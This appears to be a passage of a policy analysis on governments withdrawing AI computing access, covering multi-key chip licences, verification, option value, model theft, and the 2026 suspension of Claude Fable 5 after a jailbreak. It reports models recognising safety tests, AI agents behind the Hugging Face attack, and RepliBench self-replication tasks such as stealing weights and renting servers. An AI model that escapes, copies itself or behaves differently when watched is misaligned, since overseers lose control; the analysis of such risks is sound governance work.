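If chips need a renewable licence, several parties can share control of them by each holding a key. Suppose *n* parties hold keys and each licence needs signatures from *k* of them. If *r* parties refuse, *n* − *r* can still sign. The chips stop when *n* − *r* is smaller than *k*, so the number of refusals needed to stop them is

*n* − *k* + 1.

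If the chips need signatures from 3 of 5 parties to keep running, three parties must refuse to sign to stop them. If all five must sign, one refusal is enough, as it is under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule. The table compares the two five-party rules. Its percentages assume that each party has a 60% chance of recognising a real emergency and accidentally fails to sign in 1% of weeks. Both of these figures are invented.

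| | 3 of 5 must sign | 5 of 5 must sign |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals needed to stop the chips | 3 | 1 |
| Chance that the chips stop in a real emergency | 68% | 99% |
| Chance of an accidental stop in any week | About 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 20 |
| Lost keys the system can survive | 2 | None |
| Keys a thief needs to keep chips running | 3 | 5 |

The 5-of-5 rule is much better at stopping the chips in an emergency, but it would also stop them by accident two or three times a year. (The calculation treats the parties as independent. Allies that share intelligence would often be right or wrong together, so the true gap between the rules would probably be smaller.)

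Blackmail is a bigger problem than accidents. If all five governments must sign to keep the chips running, any one of them could refuse until the others dropped their sanctions against it. If only three must sign, it would need two others to refuse as well. But three allied governments could then keep their chips running when the other two believe there is an emergency. Neither the United States nor China is likely to accept a rule that lets the other's allies outvote it, and if both insist on a veto, either can use it for blackmail.

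How well blackmail works also depends on what a signature covers. If each licence names a particular chip, the key holders can refuse to renew a rival's licences and keep renewing their own. With Buterin's universal signatures, a government that refused to sign would stop its own data centres too, which would do great harm to the United States or China but little to a country with few chips. This may be a reason to give the keys to international bodies, as Buterin suggests, but those bodies have no data centres to lose, and their member governments could put pressure on them.

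The chips need the same number of signatures to restart, so under a 5-of-5 rule a single party could prolong a pause that everyone else wanted to end. A treaty could let any party stop the chips for two weeks and then require that party to sign unless two others supported the pause. But the hardware wouldn't enforce that requirement, and a government willing to blackmail the others might ignore it.

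The rules also determine what happens when the parties can't agree. With expiring licences, the chips stop if the parties deadlock over renewal. Under MIRI's draft, deadlock in the Executive Council leaves the existing limits in place. If governments instead had to vote for each pause, deadlock would let the computation continue.

Ansari rates cryptographic control by several parties as "speculative", his lowest level of readiness. Nobody has built a prototype, and nobody has settled who should hold the keys or what should happen when one holder doesn't respond.

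### Checking that the chips are idle

Each party to a pause would want evidence that the others had stopped. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assesses how ready the possible verification methods are and concludes that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet.

Inspections and cameras are ready to use now, provided governments let inspectors in. Inspectors would visit each declared data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. Ansari also considers inspection usable today, but notes that it requires many staff and can't provide continuous monitoring.

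Power draw is a good test if all the chips are supposed to be off. A government would struggle to explain why a supposedly idle hall with 10,000 H100s was still drawing about 15 megawatts. The test is much weaker if some AI services may continue, as under MIRI's draft, because inspectors have to distinguish permitted inference from forbidden training. According to the verification report, this would probably be difficult against a state that is trying to cheat, though temporary access to the site's code would help. Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring would raise false alarms.

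Engineers could also add tamper-detecting power meters and network monitors to existing hardware, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. These devices would report how much energy the chips used and how they communicated, but not what they were computing.

Inspectors could find out what a data centre's chips had been computing by asking the operator to account for their chip-hours. The operator would record every job, and inspectors would rerun a sample to check the record. The record would have to cover nearly all the chip-hours, because a large run can use a small share of them. A site with 100,000 chips supplies 72 million chip-hours in 30 days, and a run of 10²⁴ operations at 40% of peak speed takes only about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1% of the total. Inspectors would also have to rerun the jobs somewhere that both sides trusted not to leak secrets,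 which the verification report calls "a tall order". The UN board suggests neutral data centres that the parties would build and guard together.

A cheaper option is to restrict the network. Engineers could group 128 chips with fast internal connections but a very slow link to the outside. The link could carry text answers to users but not the much larger volume of data that groups of chips exchange during training. The verification report describes this as promising because it needs only minor changes to existing technology. Al Ramiah and colleagues are more doubtful, because researchers at Google DeepMind have achieved similar training results with about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. A bandwidth limit might therefore work at first, but inspectors would have to tighten it as training methods improved, and eventually it would slow permitted services too.

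Chips that report on themselves are the least ready. A chip could sign statements about its location and its work, so governments would not have to admit foreign inspectors. But anyone who extracted the chip's private key could forge those statements, so the verification report concludes that chips would probably need better security first. It estimates that engineers could design and test one version, a secure processor added to existing chips, in less than two years. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for hardware verification between states that range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

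### Secret sites, unequal losses and foreign chips

The most obvious objection is that a government could hide some of its chips. Even a thousand H100s, less than 1% of the computing power at a large site, could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in 29 days. The verification report recommends tracking chips from the few factories that make them, because hidden data centres are hard to find and it is increasingly possible to train one model across several small, distant sites.

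Scher and colleagues would look for chips that have already been sold using sales records, intelligence agencies, electricity data, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. They would not rely on voluntary declarations, since the United States and China would each assume that the other was hiding chips. They concede that it is hard to predict how well this would work. But one hidden run of 10²⁴ operations would use only a quarter of the computation that went into DeepSeek-R1, so a single violation need not be a disaster. Hidden chips would become more dangerous if a government had many thousands of them, or if researchers secretly kept improving their methods.

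Some countries would also lose more than others. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would give up America's technological lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets. China might object that a halt would freeze its disadvantage, because American companies could keep running better models they had trained before the agreement. Under Buterin's scheme, a country with many old or home-made chips would lose less than one that had just bought the newest locked ones.

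Supporters reply that every country would lose far more in a catastrophe than from a pause, and that members could share the benefits of permitted AI. This is a good argument to make to a government that takes the danger seriously. But Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They therefore propose starting with less demanding steps that build confidence, and adding limits as political support grows.

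Distrust of foreign-made chips is harder to overcome. China already worried that Nvidia's H20 might contain a backdoor, and it would have even more reason to distrust an American chip with a publicly known switch. The UN board says that rival states would need to audit the hardware and software together to be confident that they contain no secret backdoors. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose publishing the designs of the secure processor and its enclosure. Auditors would still have to take sample chips apart, as Petrie suggests, to check that the factory followed the designs.

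Governments could rely on inspectors instead of trusting the chips, but then they would have to let foreigners into their most sensitive data centres. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote switches is political, because many states would not accept that somebody abroad could disable their computers. Sharing the keys would weaken that objection, if states could agree on how to do it.

### What the US and China have agreed

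American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement did not limit AI chips or training.

After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the US announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

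An incident channel could help if, for example, AI agents from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese company and Beijing had to decide quickly whether the attack was deliberate. Scher and colleagues would start with similar confidence-building measures. But neither a channel nor a dialogue commits either country to count its chips, admit inspectors or stop a training run.

The United States and China still have separate and largely hostile policies on computing power. Under the November 2026 export rule, the US government alone decides whether to license large remote rentals of advanced chips to Chinese companies. China has no matching power over American data centres, and neither country has given an international body any authority over its own data centres.

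## Would withdrawing computing power reduce the danger?

Chip licences, emergency orders and treaties all cost money, and each gives somebody power over somebody else's machines. Supporters accept this because they expect the ability to withdraw computing power to make AI safer. Their argument has four premises:

1. People will learn more about the danger of an AI system after its developer gets access to the chips.
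2. They will learn it in time to act.
3. Withdrawing the computing power will stop the dangerous activity.
4. Keeping the power to withdraw will cost less than it saves.

All four might hold for one danger but not for another. For example, a suspension can stop a training run that needs 100,000 chips but might do nothing about a stolen model that runs on eight.

### The value of being able to stop

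The idea that flexibility has a value of its own comes from economists who studied land development. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a choice between developing land and preserving it when nobody yet knows what each will be worth. Because development can't be undone, an owner who waits keeps a choice that building would eliminate. Comparing only the average benefits of the two options ignores the value of keeping that choice, which makes building look better than it is. The French economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Building can still be the better decision if its benefits outweigh the lost flexibility.

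Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple formula. If *A* is the future benefit of building, *B* is the future benefit of preserving, and E means the average over everything that might happen, then

option value = E[max(*A*, *B*)] − max(E[*A*], E[*B*]).

The first term is how well an owner can expect to do if they learn the facts and then pick the better option. The second is how well they can expect to do if they have to pick now. The first is never smaller than the second, even for an owner who doesn't mind taking risks.

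A revocable grant of computing power is meant to provide this value without the wait. The developer starts work, and the government can still stop it.

Suppose a grant brings a benefit of 100 if the AI system turns out to be safe and a loss of 400 if it turns out to be dangerous, and the chance of danger is 20%. (These numbers are invented.) A permanent grant is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 400 = 0,

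which is no better than refusing access. If the government could always identify a dangerous system and stop it before it did any harm, the grant would be worth 80, and all of that would be option value.

A realistic power to stop is less reliable. If it stops the danger 70% of the time and costs 5 to maintain, the grant is worth

0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 0.3 × 400 − 5 = 51.

If the government also wrongly stops one safe use in ten, the value falls to 43.

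If the government stops a share *s* of dangerous systems and a share *w* of safe ones, the grant in this example is worth 80 × (*s* − *w*) − 5. A government that stopped systems at random would waste its money, but one that did only slightly better than chance would cover the cost, as long as *s* exceeded *w* by at least 6.25 percentage points.

The 70% may be harder to reach than it looks, because somebody has to discover the danger, act in time, and use a method that works. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, *s* is 73%. If each succeeds half the time, *s* is 12.5%. At that rate, if one safe use in ten is wrongly stopped, the power to stop computation does more harm than it prevents.

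The result also depends on how likely the danger is:

| Chance of danger | Permanent grant | Revocable grant | Revocable grant, one safe use in ten wrongly stopped | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75 | 84 | 74.5 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 51 | 43 | 0 |
| 50% | −150 | −15 | −20 | 0 |

When wrongful stops are counted, the revocable grant is the best choice if the chance of danger is between about 5% and 40%. Below that range, the wrongful stops and the upkeep outweigh the value of the protection. Above it, the government should refuse access, and the off-switch does harm if officials grant access because of it.

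Very large losses have the same effect as very likely ones. If the chance of danger is only 1% but the loss is 40,000, the grant is worth −26 even with a power that stops the danger 70% of the time. People who think AI could kill everyone therefore have reason to prefer a halt that begins before any warning sign over a switch that somebody has to use in time. The draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute includes such an early halt.

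### Collingridge's dilemma

The example assumes that somebody knows the chance of danger and the size of the loss. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, doubted that anybody can know this while a technology is new. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. A technology is easy to change early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

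His example was the car. In 1908, governments could easily have changed how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. Now everybody knows about the pollution, but cities, jobs and other industries depend on cars.

*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge thought the dilemma could be overcome. He wanted people to make decisions that are easy to correct instead of trying to predict better. A decision is easy to correct if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the damage is small and cheap to repair. Revocable access helps people correct a mistake, but it does not repair damage a system has already done.

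A legal power to withdraw access also doesn't stop people from becoming dependent on the system. If hospitals and banks come to rely on a model, officials may not dare to suspend it. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, point out that readers often neglect Collingridge's other remedies, which were to keep alternatives available and to manage how firmly a technology became established. Frontier AI relies on a few huge units and expensive specialised equipment, which leaves fewer choices open than a system of many small units would. This concentration makes the chips easier to find and switch off, but it also makes each large provider harder to do without.

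Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, objects that flexibility costs money, and that nobody can estimate the cost early on if prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge said. In 1908, nobody could have worked out the price of monitoring air pollution. A government that knows nothing about the likely mistakes can't tell how much flexibility to buy, and the mistakes might turn out to be trivial. Croy concludes that the case for staying flexible depends on some ability to predict. He would ask only that some of the options under development be easy to correct. For computing power, this favours revocable permissions for the largest training runs, where experts have some reason to expect severe harm, over a licence for every computer.

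The dilemma has proved less serious than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares it with forty years of regulatory experience. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, such as by emitting a known pollutant, or when the danger lay in a fairly small number of facilities with competent operators, as in nuclear power and aviation. They had more trouble with capabilities that were diffuse, fast-growing and hard to define. A frontier training run is more like a nuclear plant in this respect, while a model that thousands of people have downloaded is a diffuse capability.

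### Learning before and after access

AI companies and governments learn from the release of AI systems. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites research finding that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. A government may allow serious harm if it waits for such evidence, but may commit itself to a weak or badly aimed rule if it acts early. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this the "evidence dilemma", according to *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026).

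How much this supports revocable access depends on where the knowledge comes from. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish knowledge people can get without going ahead with a project from knowledge they can get only by going ahead. Biologists can study the medicinal value of forest plants while the forest stands, so a developer who wants to clear it can wait for their results. But an oil company off the California coast may have to drill to find out whether there is enough oil. The need to drill strengthens the case for some development, but not for developing everything. If a few exploratory wells would reveal nearly as much as a full oilfield, the company should start with the wells.

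People can learn about AI's dangers both before and after a model's release. The model behind the Hugging Face attack was still unreleased, so OpenAI learned about that danger without serving any customers. But no developer can test in advance everything that millions of users might try, including criminal uses nobody had thought of. For dangers of this kind, the oil example suggests granting access in stages. A developer might get permission to serve a few thousand customers, then apply for more computing power when it can show what happened.

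Some uncertainty may remain however long people wait. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit manual, notes that delay gains nothing if more information can't resolve the uncertainty. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could leave its overseers ignorant for as long as they relied on tests. Months of good results would then be weaker evidence of safety than they seemed. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed signs of recognising that it was being tested about 13% of the time in one automated safety assessment.

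### Nine days in July

In July 2026, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to trace it to its own agents. Delays like this are common in computer security. Mandiant, a Google-owned security company, reported that the intruders it investigated in 2024 had been inside a network for a median of 11 days before the victim detected them or was told about them.

Officials then have to decide what to do, and the withdrawal also takes time. If they need nine days to trace the source and one to decide, and the chips' licences last another day, the computation stops on day 11.

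Eleven days is soon enough to stop many training runs. In that time, the developer with 100,000 H100s would have finished less than two-fifths of a run of 10²⁶ operations. But eleven days is far too long to prevent the theft of a model, because a thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes at 10 gigabits a second.

Developers can slow theft. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it was limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most valuable weights. If a developer allowed only 20 gigabytes a day to leave, copying 2 terabytes would take 100 days, unless the thief found a way round the limit. An 11-day response would then be fast enough. For this danger, slowing the theft helps far more than speeding up the suspension order by a day.

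The people who can act in time may also choose not to. Michael Vermeer of RAND told USA Today that a company that shuts down a data centre risks liability and angry customers, because the shutdown stops everything else running there. If the company is not liable for damage caused by leaving the system running, it may not be in its interest to use the switch. A law could change this by making companies liable for harm they could have stopped. Vermeer is also sceptical of giving the switch to officials. Whoever uses it has to act quickly and be fairly sure it is necessary, which he thinks is harder for the government than for the company operating the model.

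Late regulation has often worked. *Social Control of Technological Risks* uses cars as an example. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up, and the controls eventually caught up. The article counts this as success only if the environment does not suddenly collapse in the meantime. Regulators would have time to respond to an AI system that made air quality slightly worse each year, but not to one that released its own weights.

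### Copied weights and smaller machines

Cutting off a developer's chips stops a model only if it can't run elsewhere. As Sastry and colleagues point out, a single copy runs on so few chips that it is extremely difficult to find. A rival state or a criminal group might steal the weights, and neither is likely to obey a suspension order.

Compression further reduces the hardware needed. The trillion-weight model from the earlier examples needs four servers with eight H100s each. Storing each weight in half a byte instead of two shrinks the model to 500 gigabytes, which fits on one server, though it usually lowers quality somewhat. If a government suspended all 100,000 of the developer's chips, the thief could still run the model on that server's eight chips.

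A large operation would need more than eight chips. If one eight-chip server could run 50 agents at once, an operation with 1,200 agents, the number that took part in the unauthorised exchange before the Hugging Face attack, would need 24 servers, or 192 chips. A cloud provider's identity checks could catch an operation of that size much more easily, though many companies could still rent that many chips.

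Anybody can download an open-weight model without having to steal it. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that these models trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. In August 2025, it found that a single high-end gaming card could run models about as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The gap may have changed since then, but if it is still measured in months, suspending a leading model because of a dangerous skill mainly gives people some time to prepare before other models have the same skill.

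Software companies could use that time to fix the flaws that a model had learned to exploit, but they might want the suspended model's help. Derek Bambauer, a law professor at the University of Florida, points out in USA Today that AI can find and repair insecure code, and that a kill switch could take this defence away. A suspension could make things worse if it cut off defenders while attackers continued with a slightly older open model. This is a good reason to let an order exempt chosen customers, as the FRONTIER Act would.

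### Moving to another supplier or country

A customer can replace a suspended model much faster than a developer can replace its chips. Thinh Nguyen told USA Today that he could switch to a Chinese model even if no American one were available. Bambauer worries that a kill-switch law would make foreign models more attractive. A hospital might prefer a slightly worse model that no American official could switch off.

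Developers need large numbers of chips, so moving is harder for them. The best evidence of how fast heavy computing can move comes from Bitcoin mining, in which specialised machines perform calculations to earn cryptocurrency. In May 2021, China had about 44% of the world's Bitcoin mining, according to researchers at the University of Cambridge. The Chinese government then ordered miners to shut down. By July, the researchers could detect almost no mining in China, and the network's total computing power had fallen by about half, though it recovered by December. Many miners had moved to other countries, and the US share doubled between April and August to about 35%. By early 2022, about a fifth of the world's mining was back in China, apparently in secret.

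The ban reduced mining worldwide for about half a year. An AI developer would probably take longer to recover from a similar ban. Bitcoin machines work independently and need little more than electricity and a slow internet connection, so miners could ship them to Texas or Kazakhstan. An AI data centre needs fast links between its chips, elaborate cooling and a large building, and American export controls restrict where the chips can go. But a developer that expected a ban could prepare a site abroad, and countries that want an AI industry would have good reason to invite the developer.

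### The shrinking size of a dangerous training run

Every limit on large training runs also becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty assumes that the operations needed for a given capability fall by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10,000 H100s about 29 days to train today would need about 3,300 of them for the same time next year, 370 in three years and 41 in five. Faster chips would reduce these numbers further.

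A government can respond by lowering its threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, recommends a mechanism for updating the threshold because better algorithms could greatly reduce the computing power an advanced model needs. It also recommends using the threshold only as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, because computing power is an imprecise measure of a model's danger. But a government that kept lowering its threshold would have to supervise more universities and small companies each year, and an ordinary business can already afford a run on 41 chips.

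Efficiency gains also help the largest developers, since a company with 100,000 chips can use the same improvements to train a much better model. The most capable systems could therefore continue to need enormous data centres, which a government can find and shut down, even as last year's capabilities spread to smaller machines. Revocable access is more useful against a danger that only the most capable current models pose than against one that any model poses once it reaches a fixed level of skill.

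### Models that copy themselves

If a model could copy its own weights to other machines, escape would no longer require a human to steal them. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published RepliBench, a set of tests for this ability. It divided self-replication into four abilities: getting money and other resources, stealing the model's own weights, installing them on new computers, and staying there for a long time. The Institute built 86 tasks in 20 groups and tested five leading models on them.

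None of the five models posed a credible threat of replicating itself, but they could do many of the tasks involved, such as renting machines from cloud providers, writing programs that spread by themselves, and stealing weights from systems with simple security. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep working. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it reached that level in nine groups.

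In December 2025 the Institute reported that models' success rate on its self-replication tests had risen from about 5% in 2023 to about 60%. It still thought models were unlikely to succeed outside the laboratory, where they would have to complete all the steps in sequence undetected. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, so the 60% figure is best read as a minimum for current ones.

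High scores on separate tasks overstate the danger, because a model must complete every step to escape. If escape took four steps and a model succeeded at each 60% of the time, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. However, a company that runs thousands of agents gives them thousands of chances. The identity checks that cloud providers already make may be unusually valuable, because they were among the hardest obstacles for the models and they apply before a copy of the model starts running.

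### What a suspension still reaches

These escape routes leave some dangers within reach of a suspension and put others beyond it.

| Danger | Can a suspension stop it? |
|---|---|
| A frontier training run in progress | Yes, if the authority can reach most of its chips |
| A model that only its developer can run | Yes, though customers may switch to a similar one |
| Thousands of agents working together | Usually, because they need many chips |
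| A stolen or published model | No, except where somebody runs it on chips the authority controls |
| A small specialised model | Rarely, because it needs too little hardware to stand out |
| Harmful information that a model has already given out | No |

A suspension works best before a model leaves its developer's control. Partly for this reason, Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating the development of models as well as their use. People can share a new pathogen's design long after the model that produced it has stopped, and a computer worm written by a model can likewise keep spreading.

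This puts two of the premises in conflict. People learn most about some dangers after a model is in wide use, but by then its weights or products may have spread, and withdrawing the developer's chips reduces the danger less. This is a form of Collingridge's dilemma. Keeping weights secure delays the loss of control, and staged access lets people learn about some dangers earlier, so together they improve revocability more than a better off-switch alone would.

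### Investing in a permission that can end

Some costs of keeping the power to withdraw computing access are easy to list, such as inspectors and security for the licensing keys. The effect on investment is harder to estimate and could be much larger. Sastry and colleagues take seriously the argument that digital technology contributed so much to growth because most computing required no permission. They also note that a threshold that affects few companies today could cover much of the AI industry as its use of computing power grows.

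Option value applies to investors too. Fisher shows that the land problem has the same mathematical form as a company's decision whether to build a factory now or wait to see what its product will sell for. Waiting has value because the company can't recover the money once it is spent. A revocable licence lets the government stop later, but it also gives the company a stronger reason to delay building.

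Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion, lasts five years and earns $2.6 billion a year after running costs. With a secure permission, the owner makes a profit of $3 billion, ignoring interest. Now suppose that at the start of each year after the first, there is a 10% chance that the government revokes the permission and pays nothing. The expected profit falls to about $650 million, and many investors would put their money elsewhere. (An owner who could sell the chips would lose less.)

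Narrow grounds for revocation would help a lot. If they reduced the yearly chance from 10% to 2%, the expected profit would recover to about $2.5 billion. But a government wants a revocable permission partly because of dangers nobody has thought of yet, and a short list of grounds may leave those out. One solution is to define the grounds by the harm, such as a risk of mass casualties, rather than by the behaviour that causes it.

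Compensation works about as well. If the government kept the 10% chance but refunded the part of the $10 billion that the owner had not yet recovered, assuming recovery of $2 billion a year, the expected profit would also be about $2.5 billion. But a government that has to pay billions may hesitate to stop a dangerous system. It would also be odd to compensate a developer whose recklessness caused the suspension, so a law could limit payment to owners who had followed the rules.

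The third remedy is to grant permission for a long term, such as five years, which would cover the useful life of most chips. This could work alongside chip licences that last a day. The law could require the authoriser to issue a new licence every day for the five years unless one of the listed grounds applied. The owner would then have a secure right, and the government could still stop the chips within a day, though the owner would have to trust the government not to interpret the grounds too broadly.

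Other licensed industries provide some evidence on how investors react, though none is a close match. The worst case for an investor is probably the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. At the time, its owner needed one permit to build the plant and another to run it. The company spent about $6 billion, but local officials refused to take part in evacuation planning, and the plant never sold power commercially. In 1989 the company agreed to sell it to New York State for one dollar.

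That year the Nuclear Regulatory Commission introduced a combined licence, which settles most safety questions before construction starts. By 2024 only two large reactors, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, had started operating under such a licence, years late and billions of dollars over budget. A more secure licence evidently doesn't make an investment worthwhile if it is too expensive for other reasons.

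Investors in Macau's casinos accept permits that they know will expire. In September 2021, less than a year before the operators' 20-year concessions were due to end, the government proposed stricter rules, and the operators' shares lost about $18 billion in value in a day. All six companies still applied for new concessions, which run for only ten years, and promised to invest about $15 billion. But they had already built their resorts, and Macau is the only part of China where casinos are legal. An AI company has more alternative locations than these operators or bidders for American radio licences.

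Compensation can take years. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government ordered the country's nuclear plants to close by 2022. The constitutional court upheld the closures in 2016 but required payment for some of the owners' losses. The government did not agree until 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion. That was ten years after the accident, twice the useful life of many AI chips. A developer that borrowed money to buy such chips would want its licence to specify from the start the amount and date of any payment.

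## Wrongful suspension and the restoration of access

Compensation paid ten years late does little for a developer that should have kept its chips. A developer can wrongly lose access because somebody makes a mistake, because a government punishes a critic or wants something from a foreign customer, or because an outsider breaks into the controls. None of these is publicly known to have stopped a large training run, but all of them have happened to other services that a supplier can shut off remotely.

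### Error, political abuse, coercion and attack

In May 2024, Google accidentally deleted the private cloud that it rented to UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google later explained that its staff had left one field blank when they set up the service a year earlier, so the software gave the service a fixed term and deleted it when the term ended. Members could not see their accounts for about a week. UniSuper recovered because it had backups, including some with another supplier. Chip licences that expire could also cut off users by accident.

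If a private company can cut off access, a government can abuse that power for political ends by threatening the company's employees. In September 2021, on the first day of Russia's parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed an app that told voters which candidate had the best chance of beating the ruling party. Allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny had made the app. Russian officials had threatened to prosecute the companies' local employees.

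The clearest recent case of pressure on a foreign customer came in March 2025, when the US government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a platform that supplied satellite images from the American company Maxar. The suspension followed a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky, and US officials presented the wider halt in aid and intelligence as pressure on Ukraine to negotiate. Access returned within about a week, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. Supporters of the policy would not call the suspension wrongful, because the United States was providing the service. But the case shows why reversibility doesn't reassure foreign customers. A government that can restore access can offer to do so in return for a concession, which it couldn't do if it had destroyed the equipment.

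Outsiders can also take over the controls. As Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, attackers entered the management network of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite service and sent commands that disabled tens of thousands of modems across Europe. A German manufacturer lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines. The US, British and EU governments blamed Russia for the attack. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

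To disable chips with offline licences, an attacker would have to interrupt the supply of licences, because the chips would not respond to a remote "off" command. Petrie lists blocking legitimate use among the threats that his embedded design must prevent. He suggests sending the chips' requests and their new licences by satellite if the usual network fails.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

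The most relevant case involves a model rather than the chips it runs on. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners who defend computer systems.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to bar every foreign national from both models, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order did not require a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* notes. But Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off both models for everyone and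 kept its other models available.

The letter gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials explained orally that they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable 5 to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company later repeated the exercise with eight other models, and that all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the suspension withheld very little from attackers. Anthropic clearly stood to benefit from this result, but anyone with access to the Amazon report could check it.

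The public evidence is consistent with the June order being an error, a punishment or honest caution. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models because the company would not let the Pentagon use them for every lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare" against Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic to Anthropic, and argued that a company that keeps describing its product as a munition should expect a government to believe it.

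On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The controls had lasted 18 days. Some reports, such as *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026), give 19 because they count up to the return of access.

The order stated no condition for lifting it. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which had issued the order.

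Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to help with testing and a significant amount of computing power for government research. The company describes these promises as partly an extension of existing work, but fixing one jailbreak didn't require them. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, so it had strong reasons to please officials who had just shown that they could stop its best product. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, mentions that another shutdown could threaten the share sale.

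The restored service was somewhat more limited. The new classifier blocks harmless programming requests more often, and subscribers could at first use only half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5. IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid'* reports that the testing group BridgeMind measured a fall in the model's debugging score from 86.2 to 25.9, though nobody had independently confirmed the figure. BridgeMind blamed the classifier for handing too many tasks to an older model.

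### Safeguards and what they slow down

Each of the main safeguards protects against some wrongful suspensions and delays something useful.

| Safeguard | What it guards against | What it slows |
|---|---|---|
| Several key holders, more than one of whom must refuse before chips stop | One corrupt official or one government acting alone | A justified emergency stop |
| Graduated measures | Overreaction to a small or doubtful danger | A full stop, if officials must try milder steps first |
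| Automatic lapse of an order | A suspension that outlasts its reason | Long investigations, because officials must keep renewing the order |
| Published reasons | Hidden motives and factual mistakes | The first hours of an emergency, and cases that rest on secret evidence |

Sharing the keys protects against wrongful suspension only if no single holder can stop the chips by refusing to sign, as any of them could under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule.

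When a suspension order lapses automatically, the holder should regain access without anyone having to act, but a chip stops running when its licence lapses. If a 45-day order ended and the authoriser still refused to issue licences, the holder would regain the legal right to use the chips but could not run them. The law would have to oblige the authoriser to resume issuing licences on the day the order ended.

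Graduated measures would probably have helped most in the Fable 5 case. Officials could have asked Anthropic to block the kind of request in the Amazon report and let everything else continue. Anthropic eventually did that, but only after every user had lost the model for more than two weeks. A 14-day limit on the order would probably have helped less, because the order would have ended on 26 June, only four days before the government lifted the controls.

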